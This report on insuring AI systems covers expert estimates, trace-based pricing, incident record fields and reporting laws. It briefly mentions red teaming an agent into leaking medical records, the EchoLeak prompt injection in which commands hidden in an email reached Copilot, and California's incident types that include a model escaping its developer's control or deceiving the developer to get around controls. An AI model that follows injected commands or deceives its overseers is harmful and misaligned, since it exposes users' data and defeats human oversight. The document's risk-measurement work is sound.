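An expert is well *calibrated* if the events she calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Nobody has enough records of AI losses to test experts' calibration on them directly.

Murray and colleagues used a weaker test. They reasoned that an expert whose best guess is far from the group's average should give a wide range, because many peers disagree. For each expert, they measured the correlation between distance from the average and width of the range. The correlations varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts widened their ranges when they disagreed with the group and others hardly did. The researchers stress that this does not measure calibration against the truth, because all nine experts could be wrong together.

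Some answers also look like plain mistakes. One expert gave a value for AI-assisted attacks that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert had ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

An insurer could better test an expert's estimates by including questions whose answers it already knows, such as how many wrong rankings an audit found at another hospital. If the expert's 90% ranges contain only half of the true answers, the insurer should widen that expert's other ranges. This still assumes that someone who is good at estimating audit results is also good at estimating rare injuries.

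### Three steps, each uncertain by a factor of three

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 seriously ill emergency patients a year, and experts give these best estimates:

1. The tool ranks 1% of them too low, which is 10 patients.
2. Staff miss 3% of those errors.
3. A missed error harms the patient and leads to a claim 1% of the time.

The product is 0.003 incidents a year, or 3 per 1,000 system-years, the same rate as in the earlier example. But the experts are only 90% sure that each percentage is between one-third and three times their estimate.

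If all three estimates were too low by a factor of three, the true rate would be 27 times higher. But independent errors partly cancel out. With a lognormal distribution for each step, the 90% range for the product extends by a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7, in each direction, from 0.45 to 20 incidents per 1,000 system-years.

The average of this distribution is about 5.9 per 1,000, nearly twice the best estimate, because the high values are much further from the middle than the low ones. At $400,000 per incident, an insurer that multiplied the three best guesses would set a pure premium of $1,200 when it needed about $2,300.

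Real incidents narrow the range quickly. The table uses Bayes' theorem to combine the experts' estimate with incident counts that happen to match their best guess.

| Evidence | 90% range, incidents per 1,000 system-years |
|---|---|
| Experts alone | 0.45 to 20 |
| Experts and 3 incidents in 1,000 system-years | 1.1 to 6.0 |
| Experts and 10 incidents in about 3,300 system-years | 1.7 to 4.7 |
| Experts and 30 incidents in 10,000 system-years | 2.2 to 3.9 |

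With ten incidents, the upper end of the range would be less than 3 times the lower end, instead of 45 times. But at this rate, 250 hospitals would take about 13 years to have ten incidents.

Estimating each step separately would be faster. In one year, 100 hospitals would produce about 1,000 wrong rankings and 30 missed errors, though probably no claims. If someone reviewed the rankings and counted both, the first step would be known almost exactly and the second to within about 30%. Multiplying the steps together would then give an estimate uncertain by a little more than a factor of three, with nearly all of the uncertainty coming from the third step. To estimate that step, the insurer could look at what happened to patients whom nurses had ranked too low without any software.

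Calibration matters here because overconfident expert estimates can outweigh new data. If the 1,000 system-years had produced ten incidents instead of three, the estimate would rise from 3 to about 9 per 1,000. If the experts had also claimed to be within 20% on each step, the same ten incidents would raise it only to about 3.8.

### Borrowed costs and test results

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* keeps the basic formula, severity × probability × usage, and finds a different source for each number. For severity, it uses the cost of similar losses that did not involve AI. A chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does so. Similarly, the hospital's insurer can use its old sepsis claims.

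This comparison is probably sound for a single claim involving one patient, but weaker for a fault that repeats. A tired nurse makes mistakes until her shift ends, but a faulty software release could misrank every patient with the same symptoms until someone notices. Juries may also treat a hospital that relied on software more harshly than one whose nurse made an honest mistake, and old settlements can't show whether they will.

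The blueprint estimates probability with *performance evaluations*, which test a system on the kind of work it will do. The insurer could run several thousand old patient records through the triage tool and count the wrong rankings. This tests the current version of this tool, whereas an industry average would describe other tools and older versions. But the test covers only the first of the three steps. It won't show whether nurses at this hospital catch the errors, or whether next winter's patients will resemble those in the old records.

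For the largest losses, the blueprint recommends *red teaming*, in which testers try to make the system fail as badly as possible. The results seem closer to a lower limit on the worst case than to the upper limit on severity that the blueprint suggests. If testers get an AI agent to send out medical records, the insurer knows that this can happen, but a more persistent attacker might succeed where testers fail.

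Usage is the easiest of the three to measure if the developer agrees to share telemetry, such as the number of requests a customer sends to the model.

### Pricing from activity logs

An AI agent leaves a log, or *trace*, of each action it takes. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* describes a way to price insurance from these logs in three stages:

1. Software sorts the actions into types, such as reading a file, changing a database or making a payment.
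2. Fixed rules score each action on how hard it is to undo, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent was, when it happened, and how clearly the log would prove that the agent caused a loss. An action that changes nothing scores zero.
3. A formula turns the scores into a probability of failure. The insurer combines this with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the policy to get an expected claim.

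In the paper's worked example, DataSync, an agent repairs some code and then updates a company's live database. Eight of its ten actions change nothing. The riskiest overwrites live records without a trial run. The rules give a 22.1% probability of failure, and with $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. An allowance for extreme losses and a small administrative charge bring the premium to $12,324.

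These figures look more exact than they are. The formula is a logistic curve whose two parameters, 6 and −3, are default values not based on insurance claims. Changing the −3 to −4 would reduce the expected loss to about $2,800.

The main test used 25,000 simulated tasks. A flat price per product differed from the true expected loss by $17,700 on average, while the trace-based price differed by $569. But the simulation generated each log from the same probability of failure that the pricing method had to estimate, so a small error was likely. On 5,000 real logs from coding agents, the risk score ranked a failed task as riskier than a successful one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

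An expert reviewed the labels on 300 real logs and accepted 295 unchanged. According to the paper, this supports the labelling rules but not the dollar amounts. In another test on 1,000 real logs, intervening before the riskiest actions reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. Those losses were also calculated from the rules, because nobody had recorded what the agents' mistakes cost.

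The paper used 31 public losses, from $812 to $2.3 billion, to check that its amounts were plausible, and states that these losses are "not for event-frequency estimation". It also says its results are not final insurance rates. The method is better suited to dividing a total premium among customers. Even if every probability is ten times too high, a customer whose agent edits live records should still pay more than one whose agent only reads them. The method would suit an agent that changes the pumps' dose limits better than a triage tool, which performs the same action for every patient.

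### Scores in place of probabilities

Security teams often rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the 0-to-10 severity scale that accompanies the public list of flaws. In version 3, part of the score comes from multiplying several weights. A flaw that attackers can exploit from anywhere on the internet gets 0.85 for its *attack vector*, and one they can exploit only from a neighbouring network gets 0.62.

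The formula multiplies these weights as if they were probabilities. In their 2021 paper, Radanliev and colleagues concluded that the values, 0.85 and 0.62, came from experts' statements, not measurements. The second weight is 27% lower than the first, but pumps on an internal network could suffer 10% or 99% fewer attacks than pumps on the open internet.

The experts designed the scale to help people decide which flaws to fix first. It can do that even if a flaw that scores 8 is not twice as dangerous as one that scores 4, and the experts never claimed that it was. It is a mistake to multiply the score by a dollar amount and treat the result as an expected loss.

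It is easy to mistake category numbers for quantities. Radanliev and colleagues sorted national strategies and assessment methods into numbered categories and stated that the numbers had no value, but then fitted a curve through them and reported a trend.

Analysts can check a score against what happens if it predicts something observable. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, from the organisation that maintains CVSS, estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. Its developers fitted it to records of attacks. The hospital's insurer would still need to know how likely attackers are to reach these pumps, and what would happen to the patients if they did.

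### Dependency models for connected devices

A fault in one connected device can disable others that rely on it. Radanliev and colleagues proposed a model of this in 2024. The analyst draws the network as a set of components joined by arrows, then gives each component an index that counts everything its failure would affect:

index = 1 + the sum of the indices of the components that directly depend on it

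(The published formula leaves out the 1, which would make every index zero, but the surrounding text describes counting components.) Dividing by the highest index in the network gives the impact as a share of the worst case.

Suppose a hospital server sends dose limits to two gateways, and each gateway serves 150 pumps. A pump has an index of 1, a gateway 151 and the server 303. Dividing each index by 303 gives an impact of 0.003 for a pump, 0.50 for a gateway and 1 for the server. The hospital can work out without any loss data that it should protect the server first.

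The index leaves out how often a gateway fails. It also treats a pump that delivers morphine the same as one that delivers salt water. To estimate a loss, the insurer would have to add data on failure rates, injuries and costs from other sources.

The formula also assumes that each component has only one connection to the server. If the hospital links every pump to both gateways as a backup, a gateway's index rises to 301 and the server's to 603. A gateway's impact is therefore still 0.50, even though the failure of one gateway would no longer cut off any pumps.

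A map that covered many customers could also give the insurer the inventory of shared components that it needs to limit accumulation.

### Whether to act on an unchecked estimate

Supporters of structured judgement argue that the insurer has to set a price anyway, and that an underwriter who refuses to write down a probability still relies on one. Murray and colleagues add that numbers make it possible to learn from mistakes. No outcome can disprove an expert's warning that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime, but if a model predicts ten times the damage and yearly losses don't change, the model clearly needs correcting.

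They also cite aviation. US guidance requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. Nobody can test a new design for that long, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of its parts. Aircraft makers have test results and service records for many of those parts, but most of the probabilities in the AI models come from judgement. The aviation example therefore supports the method of calculation more than the probabilities used in it.

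Sceptics worry that readers will give too much weight to numbers that seem precise, and Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, warn of the same problem. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures from their cyberattack study for decisions yet.

Srivastava and Sah's analysis of Knight Capital shows what can go wrong. The trading firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. In applying their formula, Srivastava and Sah assume a maximum loss of $500 million, use an automation level of 0.9 as the chance that a failure causes harm, and conclude that the release had a 98% probability of failing. This treats one disastrous loss as the average for such releases. They then assume that closer oversight would have reduced the 0.9 to 0.15 and report an 83% lower loss, which only restates the assumed reduction. They present the case as an illustration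 and leave testing to later research.

One compromise is to report only broad bands. Touzet and colleagues describe a scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues that sorts likelihoods into coarse levels instead of giving exact probabilities. This prevents false precision, but an estimate may be too uncertain to fit in one band. With bands of 0.1 to 1, 1 to 10 and 10 to 100 incidents per 1,000 system-years, the triage estimate would span all three.

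Whether an estimate is good enough depends on the decision. At $400,000 per incident, the experts' range of 0.45 to 20 incidents per 1,000 system-years means expected claims of $180 to $8,000 per hospital each year. If the hospital asks its insurer to fund an extra nurse at $50,000 a year, the insurer can refuse without better data, because even the highest figure is far below the cost. (The hospital may still want the nurse, since a settlement doesn't measure what a death costs a family.)

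A software alert that costs $1,000 a year and halves the number of missed errors is a harder case. By the experts' estimate, it would save the insurer between $90 and $4,000 a year, which could be less or more than the alert costs. With the ten incidents in the table, the estimated saving would be between about $340 and $930, and the insurer would know that the alert costs more than it saves in claims.

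## Common definitions and fields for incident records

Records of ten incidents would narrow the insurer's estimate considerably, but they would probably have to come from several hospitals and insurers. Those organisations may not agree on what counts as an incident, or on whether a series of related events is one incident or several.

Suppose a smart-lock manufacturer sends out a faulty update to its face-recognition model, and 10,000 locks stop opening. Most owners have a spare key or wait for the fix, but 3,000 pay a locksmith $150 each. This could be recorded as one incident, 3,000 or 10,000, depending on whether the rule counts faulty updates, owners who lost money or locks that failed.

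| Counting rule | Incidents | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| One per faulty release | 1 | $450,000 |
| One per household that paid a locksmith | 3,000 | $150 |
| One per disabled lock | 10,000 | $45 |
| Only events that injured someone | 0 | None |

The first three rules all give a total loss of $450,000, because a higher count comes with a lower average loss. An analyst can use any of them to estimate the expected loss, provided the frequency and severity follow the same rule. An analyst who multiplied the count from the manufacturer's list of disabled locks by the average loss from an insurer that treats the update as one event would get $4.5 billion.

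The spread of losses is harder to get right. Three thousand locksmith bills exceed the actuaries' standard of 1,082 claims, but all of them came from one faulty release. An insurer that treated the bills as independent would wrongly think it knew the frequency to within about 3%.

Insurers have disputed the same question in court. After 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center argued that two planes meant two insured events, and its insurers argued for one. Juries sided with some insurers and against others, largely because the policies had different wording.

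A database can avoid the choice by recording each loss separately and giving all losses from one cause the same reference number. US property insurers already do this for storms, using catastrophe numbers that a company called PCS assigns and insurers attach to their claims. With a similar number for the faulty update, an analyst could group losses by release to study accumulation, or look at them by household to study the typical bill.

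### Definitions that disagree

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that definitions of an AI incident fall into two groups. The EU's AI Act and the OECD require actual harm, while broader definitions such as AIID's include near misses. If every owner in the example had a spare key, probably only the broader definitions would count the update as an incident.

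AIAAIC's definition of an incident refers to an event that "becomes public". If a manufacturer repaired the locks without the failure becoming public, the failure would not count as an incident under that definition, however much the locksmiths cost.

A planned international standard may add another definition of an AI incident. At the OECD's request, ISO and IEC, two global standards bodies, are drafting ISO/IEC 25870 to turn the OECD's reporting framework into a formal standard. In the presentation *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, Garris, the project's editor, says the working draft defines an AI incident as an event that "results or can result in harm", including near misses. A count based on this definition would therefore include many events that the OECD counts separately as hazards. Analysts could convert one count into the other if every record stated whether harm occurred.

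People who accept the same definition can still disagree about which events it covers. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, object to AIAAIC listing smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre, because no AI application caused it. But the OECD's definition includes environmental harm that the development of an AI system indirectly led to, and the turbines powered an AI data centre. Agarwal and Nene also doubt that a copyright lawsuit over training data fits the OECD's definition, although the 2024 wording covers breaches of intellectual property law during development.

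Databases must also separate incidents from reports about them. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used an AIID dataset with 3,805 reports on 815 incidents, or nearly five reports per incident. AIID's editors can also label an event a "variant" of an earlier incident if the two share causes, harms and type of system. Editors could therefore record a second lock maker's faulty update as a variant of the first instead of as a new incident, and the incident count would not rise.

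Severity has the same problem. In one AIID incident, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent. AIID's description gives 24 workers hospitalised, while one report's headline gives 54 treated. Both figures can be correct, and either could go in a field labelled "number injured".

### Two databases with six fields in common

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that AIAAIC and AIID had six fields in common: an identifier, a title, a description, a date, the developer and the deployer. AIID also had a field for the people harmed or nearly harmed. AIAAIC had 12 fields that AIID lacked, including country, sector, system name and two for harm, though it showed its harm data only to paying members.

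The number of shared fields depends on whether AIAAIC's "Description/links" field counts as an incident summary, and it could reasonably count either way. In their paper on a standard schema, the same two researchers state that AIAAIC has no incident summary field, which leaves five fields in common.

An analyst could merge the two databases on those few fields and remove some duplicates by comparing dates and companies. But the merged file would contain no costs, and it would have no sector for incidents that appear only in AIID, so a hospital insurer would have to read the descriptions to find the health care incidents.

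### The smallest useful record

An actuary could work with eight items for each loss. For a triage error, they might look like this:

- event and date: a patient with sepsis ranked as non-urgent, 2026 (the exact day stays in the hospital's files)
- system and version: the triage tool, version 4.2
- role of the AI: contributed, because a nurse also missed the error
- cause: a fault in the latest release
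- exposure: 13,000 patients ranked by version 4.2 at this hospital, from April to June
- loss by type: $600,000 in compensation, $90,000 in legal fees and $35,000 in extra care
- currency: US dollars at 2026 prices
- related events: the reference number of the faulty release

Each item prevents a particular mistake. Without loss types, an insurer that doesn't cover legal fees couldn't remove them from the loss figures. Without currencies, a file could treat 600,000 rupees as equal to 600,000 dollars, and nobody could correct the error without going back to the sources.

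The record also has to change over time, because a claim may take years to settle. Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template that distinguishes initial, follow-up and final reports, and lets reporters mark some entries as known, estimated or unknown. An actuary needs both features. A database that never updates its first estimates will probably understate the large claims that take longest to settle.

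Dates need definitions too. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the "end date" in the European Commission's draft template could mean when the company fixed the system or when the harm stopped. These might be hours apart for the locks, but a patient injured by a triage error might live with the harm for decades after the fix.

Of the eight items, exposure is the one an incident form can't fully capture, because only organisations that had an incident fill one in. Suppose 200 hospitals run version 4.1 without trouble and 50 run version 4.2, two of which have an incident. At best, the incident forms could show that 50 hospitals run version 4.2, which gives a rate of 2 in 50, or 4%. The rate across both versions is 2 in 250, or 0.8%, but the 200 hospitals running version 4.1 would have sent no forms. Somebody must therefore regularly collect separate figures on how much each version is used,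 whether or not anything went wrong. Motor insurers get the equivalent figures from their policy records, which list every insured car, not only those that crashed.

### What the existing schemes collect

The OECD's reporting framework is the most influential scheme for AI. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) selects 29 criteria from 88 candidates and makes seven mandatory: the title, the description, how the AI relates to the incident, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. A valid report on the locks could therefore omit the date, the model version and the $450,000. Countries may make more criteria mandatory.

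The framework's scale runs from "hazard" to "disaster" and does not measure severity in money. A separate optional item covers economic losses, deaths, injuries, compensation and the number of people affected. The item closest to a measure of exposure is "breadth of deployment", with levels such as a pilot project, a company or city, and a whole sector or country. A triage tool used in five hospitals and one used in 500 could both count as broad deployments.

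Another problem is that one option for the AI's role combines overreliance with intentional misuse, so a nurse who trusted a wrong ranking could fall into the same category as a criminal who manipulated the tool. An insurer would want to price those two risks separately.

After an incident enters AIID, editors add detail by labelling it with taxonomies, which are sets of categories. CSETv1, from a research centre at Georgetown University, has 70 criteria, mostly about harm and its setting. GMF (Goals, Methods and Failures) has 18, about what the system was for, how it worked and why it failed. GMF editors also mark each label as known to be right or only possible. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of AIID's taxonomies to the whole database.

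Agarwal and Nene propose 30 fields, four of them about the submitter. Six of the 30, including version, severity and cause, are in neither AIID's basic record nor AIAAIC's. They also propose categories for incidents in telecoms, energy and similar infrastructure, and their examples include faulty smart meters and sensors. In these categories, severity describes the size of a disruption, from a brief slowdown to a nationwide outage, so it would be a poor guide to what a hospital owes one injured patient.

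Agarwal works at India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), which has produced a standard on the same subject, TEC 57090:2025. The Government of India (2026) notified it in April under its telecoms law. Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* lists the application, cause, location, sector and severity among the details in an earlier draft of the standard. India has also taken the idea to the ITU, the UN's telecoms agency. In June, India proposed a revision of the ITU's draft schema for AI incidents in cable networks and the devices attached to them (ITU, 2026).

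VERIS, a vocabulary that the telecoms company Verizon developed, is the established scheme for security incidents. It describes who caused an incident, what they did, which asset they affected, and whether the asset lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. It includes accidents, so it could record the lock update as an error that made the locks unavailable. Of the schemes compared here, VERIS comes closest to meeting an insurer's need for cost data, because it has fields for the amount and currency of each type of loss, though these fields are optional.

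| Item | OECD framework | AIID with taxonomies | Agarwal and Nene | Sidhu and colleagues | VERIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event and date | Event required, date optional | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System and version | Optional | System only | Yes | Yes | Type of asset |
| Role of the AI | Required | In part | No separate field | Yes | No |
| Cause | In part | Yes, in GMF | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exposure | Broad levels, optional | No | No | No | Victim's size only |
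| Loss by type | Optional | Type of harm | Type of harm | Type of harm, one item for economic damage | Yes |
| Currency | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Related events | No | Variants | No | Links reports on one incident | Yes |

An insurer that combined VERIS's cost fields with the OECD's field for the AI's role would still have no usable exposure figure, because VERIS records revenue and number of employees only for organisations that had an incident.

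ETSI EN 303 645 sets security requirements for consumer devices such as smart locks. It excludes devices intended mainly for health care, so it wouldn't apply to the infusion pumps. It requires a clear model name and a public way to report security flaws, and recommends that manufacturers who collect telemetry check it for anomalies. These measures could help someone fill in an incident record, but the standard doesn't define one. CEN and CENELEC's work on a quality-management standard for the EU AI Act deals more with a company's procedures, including those for reporting serious incidents, than with the fields of a shared database.

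*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026), from the European standards body ETSI, sets up a directory of AI incident resources. Each entry gives details such as name, address, contact and access terms, so that operators of databases with different formats can find each other. ETSI chose this decentralised design because outside collectors, governments and AI companies need different information. A second part defines an incident record that follows the OECD's structure. An analyst could use the directory to find databases, but would still have to convert their fields to a common format before combining the data.

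### Insurers' own claims codes

In November 2026 the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), which represents US insurers, announced that it was developing a standard template for collecting data on closed claims (Hemenway 2026, *APCIA Says Claims Data Standards in Works to Better Combat Criticism*). The template doesn't appear to cover AI. The announcement followed press reports that many car and home insurance claims end without a payment. APCIA's chair, David Bell, said insurers close claims without payment for many reasons besides a refusal of cover. But they don't record those reasons consistently, so the industry can't readily say how common each one is.

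The template could still help with AI later if it had a code for claims refused under an AI exclusion, since those incidents could then at least be counted. APCIA's difficulty also suggests that standard codes don't develop on their own. Car and home insurers have handled claims for decades and still lack standard codes for something as basic as why a claim closed.

### What AI agents add

An investigator can get most of what they need about a triage tool from its version number, but an AI agent's behaviour depends on much more. Suppose an agent that manages the hospital's pumps sends out a wrong dose limit. The model may be the same one that worked last month, but the hospital may since have given the agent access to another database, or a supplier may have changed a tool the agent uses.

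*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors include the training data, the developer's standing instructions and the *scaffolding*, which is the code that connects a model to its tools. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent found. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, interpret, decide or act correctly, though the paper stresses that the term doesn't imply a human-like mind.

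To tell these apart, they recommend that developers and deployers put some information in every report and keep the more sensitive part for investigators.

| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive extracts | Full inputs and outputs of the model and other components |
| System details | Exact model and system version, public documents, harmless settings | Training and design records, logs of changes |
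| Tools | Name, version and what each lets the agent do | Actions attempted, results returned, errors |

Public databases contain almost none of this. Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Public advisories don't show whether the model failed to distinguish commands hidden in an email from the user's own, or recognised the hidden commands and followed them anyway.

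The logs that could answer such questions may be deleted before insurers need them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after it detected a breach of its usage rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an incident needs investigation or the setting is risky. But a patient may not sue until a year after the incident, and a hospital might opt out of storage to protect confidential records.

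An insurer could manage with much less than the full log. For each task, the hospital could record the versions of the model and scaffolding, the list of tools, the agent's permissions and whether a person approved the action. This summary needn't contain patient data, and counting such summaries would also measure exposure. The insurer could use the summaries to compare agents that can change dose limits with agents that can only read them, but not to work out why an agent failed.

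Logs also don't capture every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Incident records therefore need a free-text field where a person can report, for example, that a dose looks wrong.

### Fixed categories and free text

A computer can count ticked boxes immediately, but the boxes leave out detail. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example of two crashes involving the same kind of self-driving car, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misread stop sign. A coarse taxonomy could put both in the same category, collisions with injuries, although an engineer would fix the two faults differently.

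Free text keeps the difference and helps identify duplicates. When Russo and colleagues trained software to match new reports to existing AIID incidents, adding the description to the title improved ranking scores by 15 to 25 percentage points on average. Short descriptions worked slightly better than long ones, so reporters may not need to write much. But a person or software has to interpret the text before anyone can count it.

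People also choose the wrong category when they fill in records, which matters most for rare categories. Suppose 100 of an insurer's 10,000 claims involve AI. Claims handlers correctly mark 80 of them as AI claims, but they also mark 198 (2%) of the other 9,900. The database shows 278 AI claims, and fewer than a third of them involve AI.

If auditors read the descriptions of a sample of claims and measure both error rates, they can correct the total:

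true number = (marked claims − false-mark rate × all claims) / (correct-mark rate − false-mark rate)

In this example, the formula gives (278 − 0.02 × 10,000) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 100. It corrects the count but doesn't identify which 80 of the marked claims are real, so an average cost calculated from the marked claims could still be badly wrong. Someone would have to read all 278 files to identify them, which works only if the handlers wrote down what happened.

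### The case against early standards

Some of today's categories will probably be wrong. Sidhu and colleagues give the example that a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the categories fixes this but makes comparisons with earlier years unreliable, because a rise in one category may only mean that its definition changed.

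The OECD's selection process partly supports this objection. Perset and colleagues kept ten criteria because they appeared in at least three of four existing sources: AIID, the OECD's own news monitor, its scheme for classifying AI systems and its portal for product recalls. None of the four is an insurance record. The other 19 criteria were added to fill gaps, but none covers currency or a measurable exposure. The ISO/IEC draft has grown to 36 data elements and is meant to stay compatible with the OECD's list, so an omission could persist unless someone adds the missing field before the draft's planned completion in October 2027.

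Perset and colleagues argue for agreeing on a framework now because aligning national systems later would be costly and inefficient. That seems right for facts that don't depend on a theory of how AI fails, such as the date, the version, the amount paid and the number of patients ranked, which will mean much the same in ten years. Categories of cause are much less settled, so a standard could number each edition of its list of causes and require a short description of the incident alongside the cause code. Analysts could then use the descriptions to reclassify old incidents. But they couldn't work out in 2036 how many patients version 4.2 had ranked in the spring of 2026 unless someone had counted them at the time.

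## Laws that require incident reports

Several governments now require companies to report incidents involving AI systems or connected devices that the companies would rather keep private. The main purpose of these laws is to let a regulator step in before more people get hurt, and one alarming report may be enough for that. The laws are less useful to an insurer, because none of those in the table (as of December 2026) collects data on incidents, exposure and costs together.

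| Law and status | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees | Cost or exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed to December 2027 or August 2028) | Developer | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches | National authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | Nothing required | Number of users affected, in the draft form |
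| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk (since August 2025) | Developer of the model | Serious incident, as above | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | AI Office | Nothing required | Harm caused, no exposure |
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Neither |
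| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same, if revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Yearly report | Neither |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (reports since September 2026) | Makers of connected products | Flaw that attackers are exploiting; severe security incident | 24 hours, with details after 72 | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Trends | Countries where the product is on sale |
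| EU NIS2 Directive (in force through national laws) | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, including hospitals | Significant cyber incident | 24 hours, details after 72, final report in a month | National response team or authority | Trends | Severity and impact, no exposure |
| US CIRCIA (starts when the final rule takes effect) | Operators of critical infrastructure | Substantial cyber incident; ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 for a ransom | CISA | Anonymised quarterly findings | Economic impact, in the proposed rule |
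| FDA device reports (in force) | Device makers, importers and hospitals | Death or serious injury; for makers, also malfunctions that could cause either | Makers 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent; hospitals 10 working days | FDA, the maker or both | Individual reports, without patients' names | Neither |

Illinois's SB 315, which is similar to California's law, takes effect in January 2027. From 2028 it will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year. Auditors who compared a developer's internal logs with its official reports could count the incidents it had not reported.

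Congress has not passed a federal equivalent, though Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have published a draft. A separate federal order covers crashes of automated vehicles. CSIS wants the government to build an AI incident database at NIST, the US standards agency. It calls this the cheapest of its four proposals and says the other three depend on it.

### High-risk systems in the EU

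The EU AI Act puts the main duty to report on the developer, which it calls the "provider". The Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, so the developer of the hospital's tool would have to report serious incidents if it sold the tool in Europe.

It wouldn't have to report yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for listed uses such as triage to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The regulation did not change the reporting article, so the duty has formally applied since August 2026. But the postponed rules include those that define a high-risk system, so it is hard to see who could owe a report before they apply.

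Some tools may never be subject to the reporting duty. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the rules will apply to a system already on the market only if its developer later modifies it substantially. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes. A private hospital could therefore keep using an old triage tool for years without its developer having to report incidents, even though old tools have the longest records.

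The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) includes an example much like the triage case. An AI system classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. The developer would have to report the resulting harm even though the doctor made the final decision.

However, the triage tool is probably also a medical device, and for medical devices the AI Act requires developers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. If a patient died, the developer would report the death under the EU's medical-device law instead. This avoids reporting the same death twice, but an analyst who counted only AI Act reports would find no deaths caused by AI in medical devices.

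The draft also sets high thresholds. A disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is irreversible, for example because equipment has to be rebuilt or patient records are permanently lost. If a hospital's pumps lost their network connection for a day and nobody was hurt, the outage wouldn't qualify. Damage to property should exceed 5% of the purchase price. The Commission argues that without such a filter, authorities would receive reports of many incidents that need no action from them. The filter makes sense for an authority with a small staff, but it removes most of the incidents an actuary would want to count.

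The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has fields for the software version, the firmware version, and the dates of the incident and its detection. It has no field for money lost or for the number of systems in use. It has a field for the number of users affected, but that number may leave out people harmed who are not users, such as patients when nurses use a triage tool.

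The form also states that a report is not a conclusion that the AI system failed or caused the incident, which may make developers more willing to file one. An analyst therefore has to wait for the final report, in which the developer either describes the probable root cause or explains why the incident was not reportable.

### The largest models

The AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office. It presumes systemic risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. A voluntary code of practice, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), fills in the details. Developers that sign the code agree to send a first report within 2 to 15 days (depending on severity), an update every four weeks, and a final report within 60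 days of resolving the incident.

The code goes further than the high-risk rules in some ways. Signatories must look for incidents in news stories, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report problems. Their reports must cover the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and any related patterns they have noticed, such as near misses. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

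California's law has a much narrower trigger. Sidhu and colleagues list its four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

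A catastrophic risk here means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The fourth kind of incident requires no actual harm, so California collects reports of at least one kind of near miss. New York originally planned a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but has adopted California's definition.

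A wrong triage ranking would meet none of these descriptions, even if the patient died as a result. California's report is also very short. The developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a plain description, and states whether the incident involved its internal use of the model.

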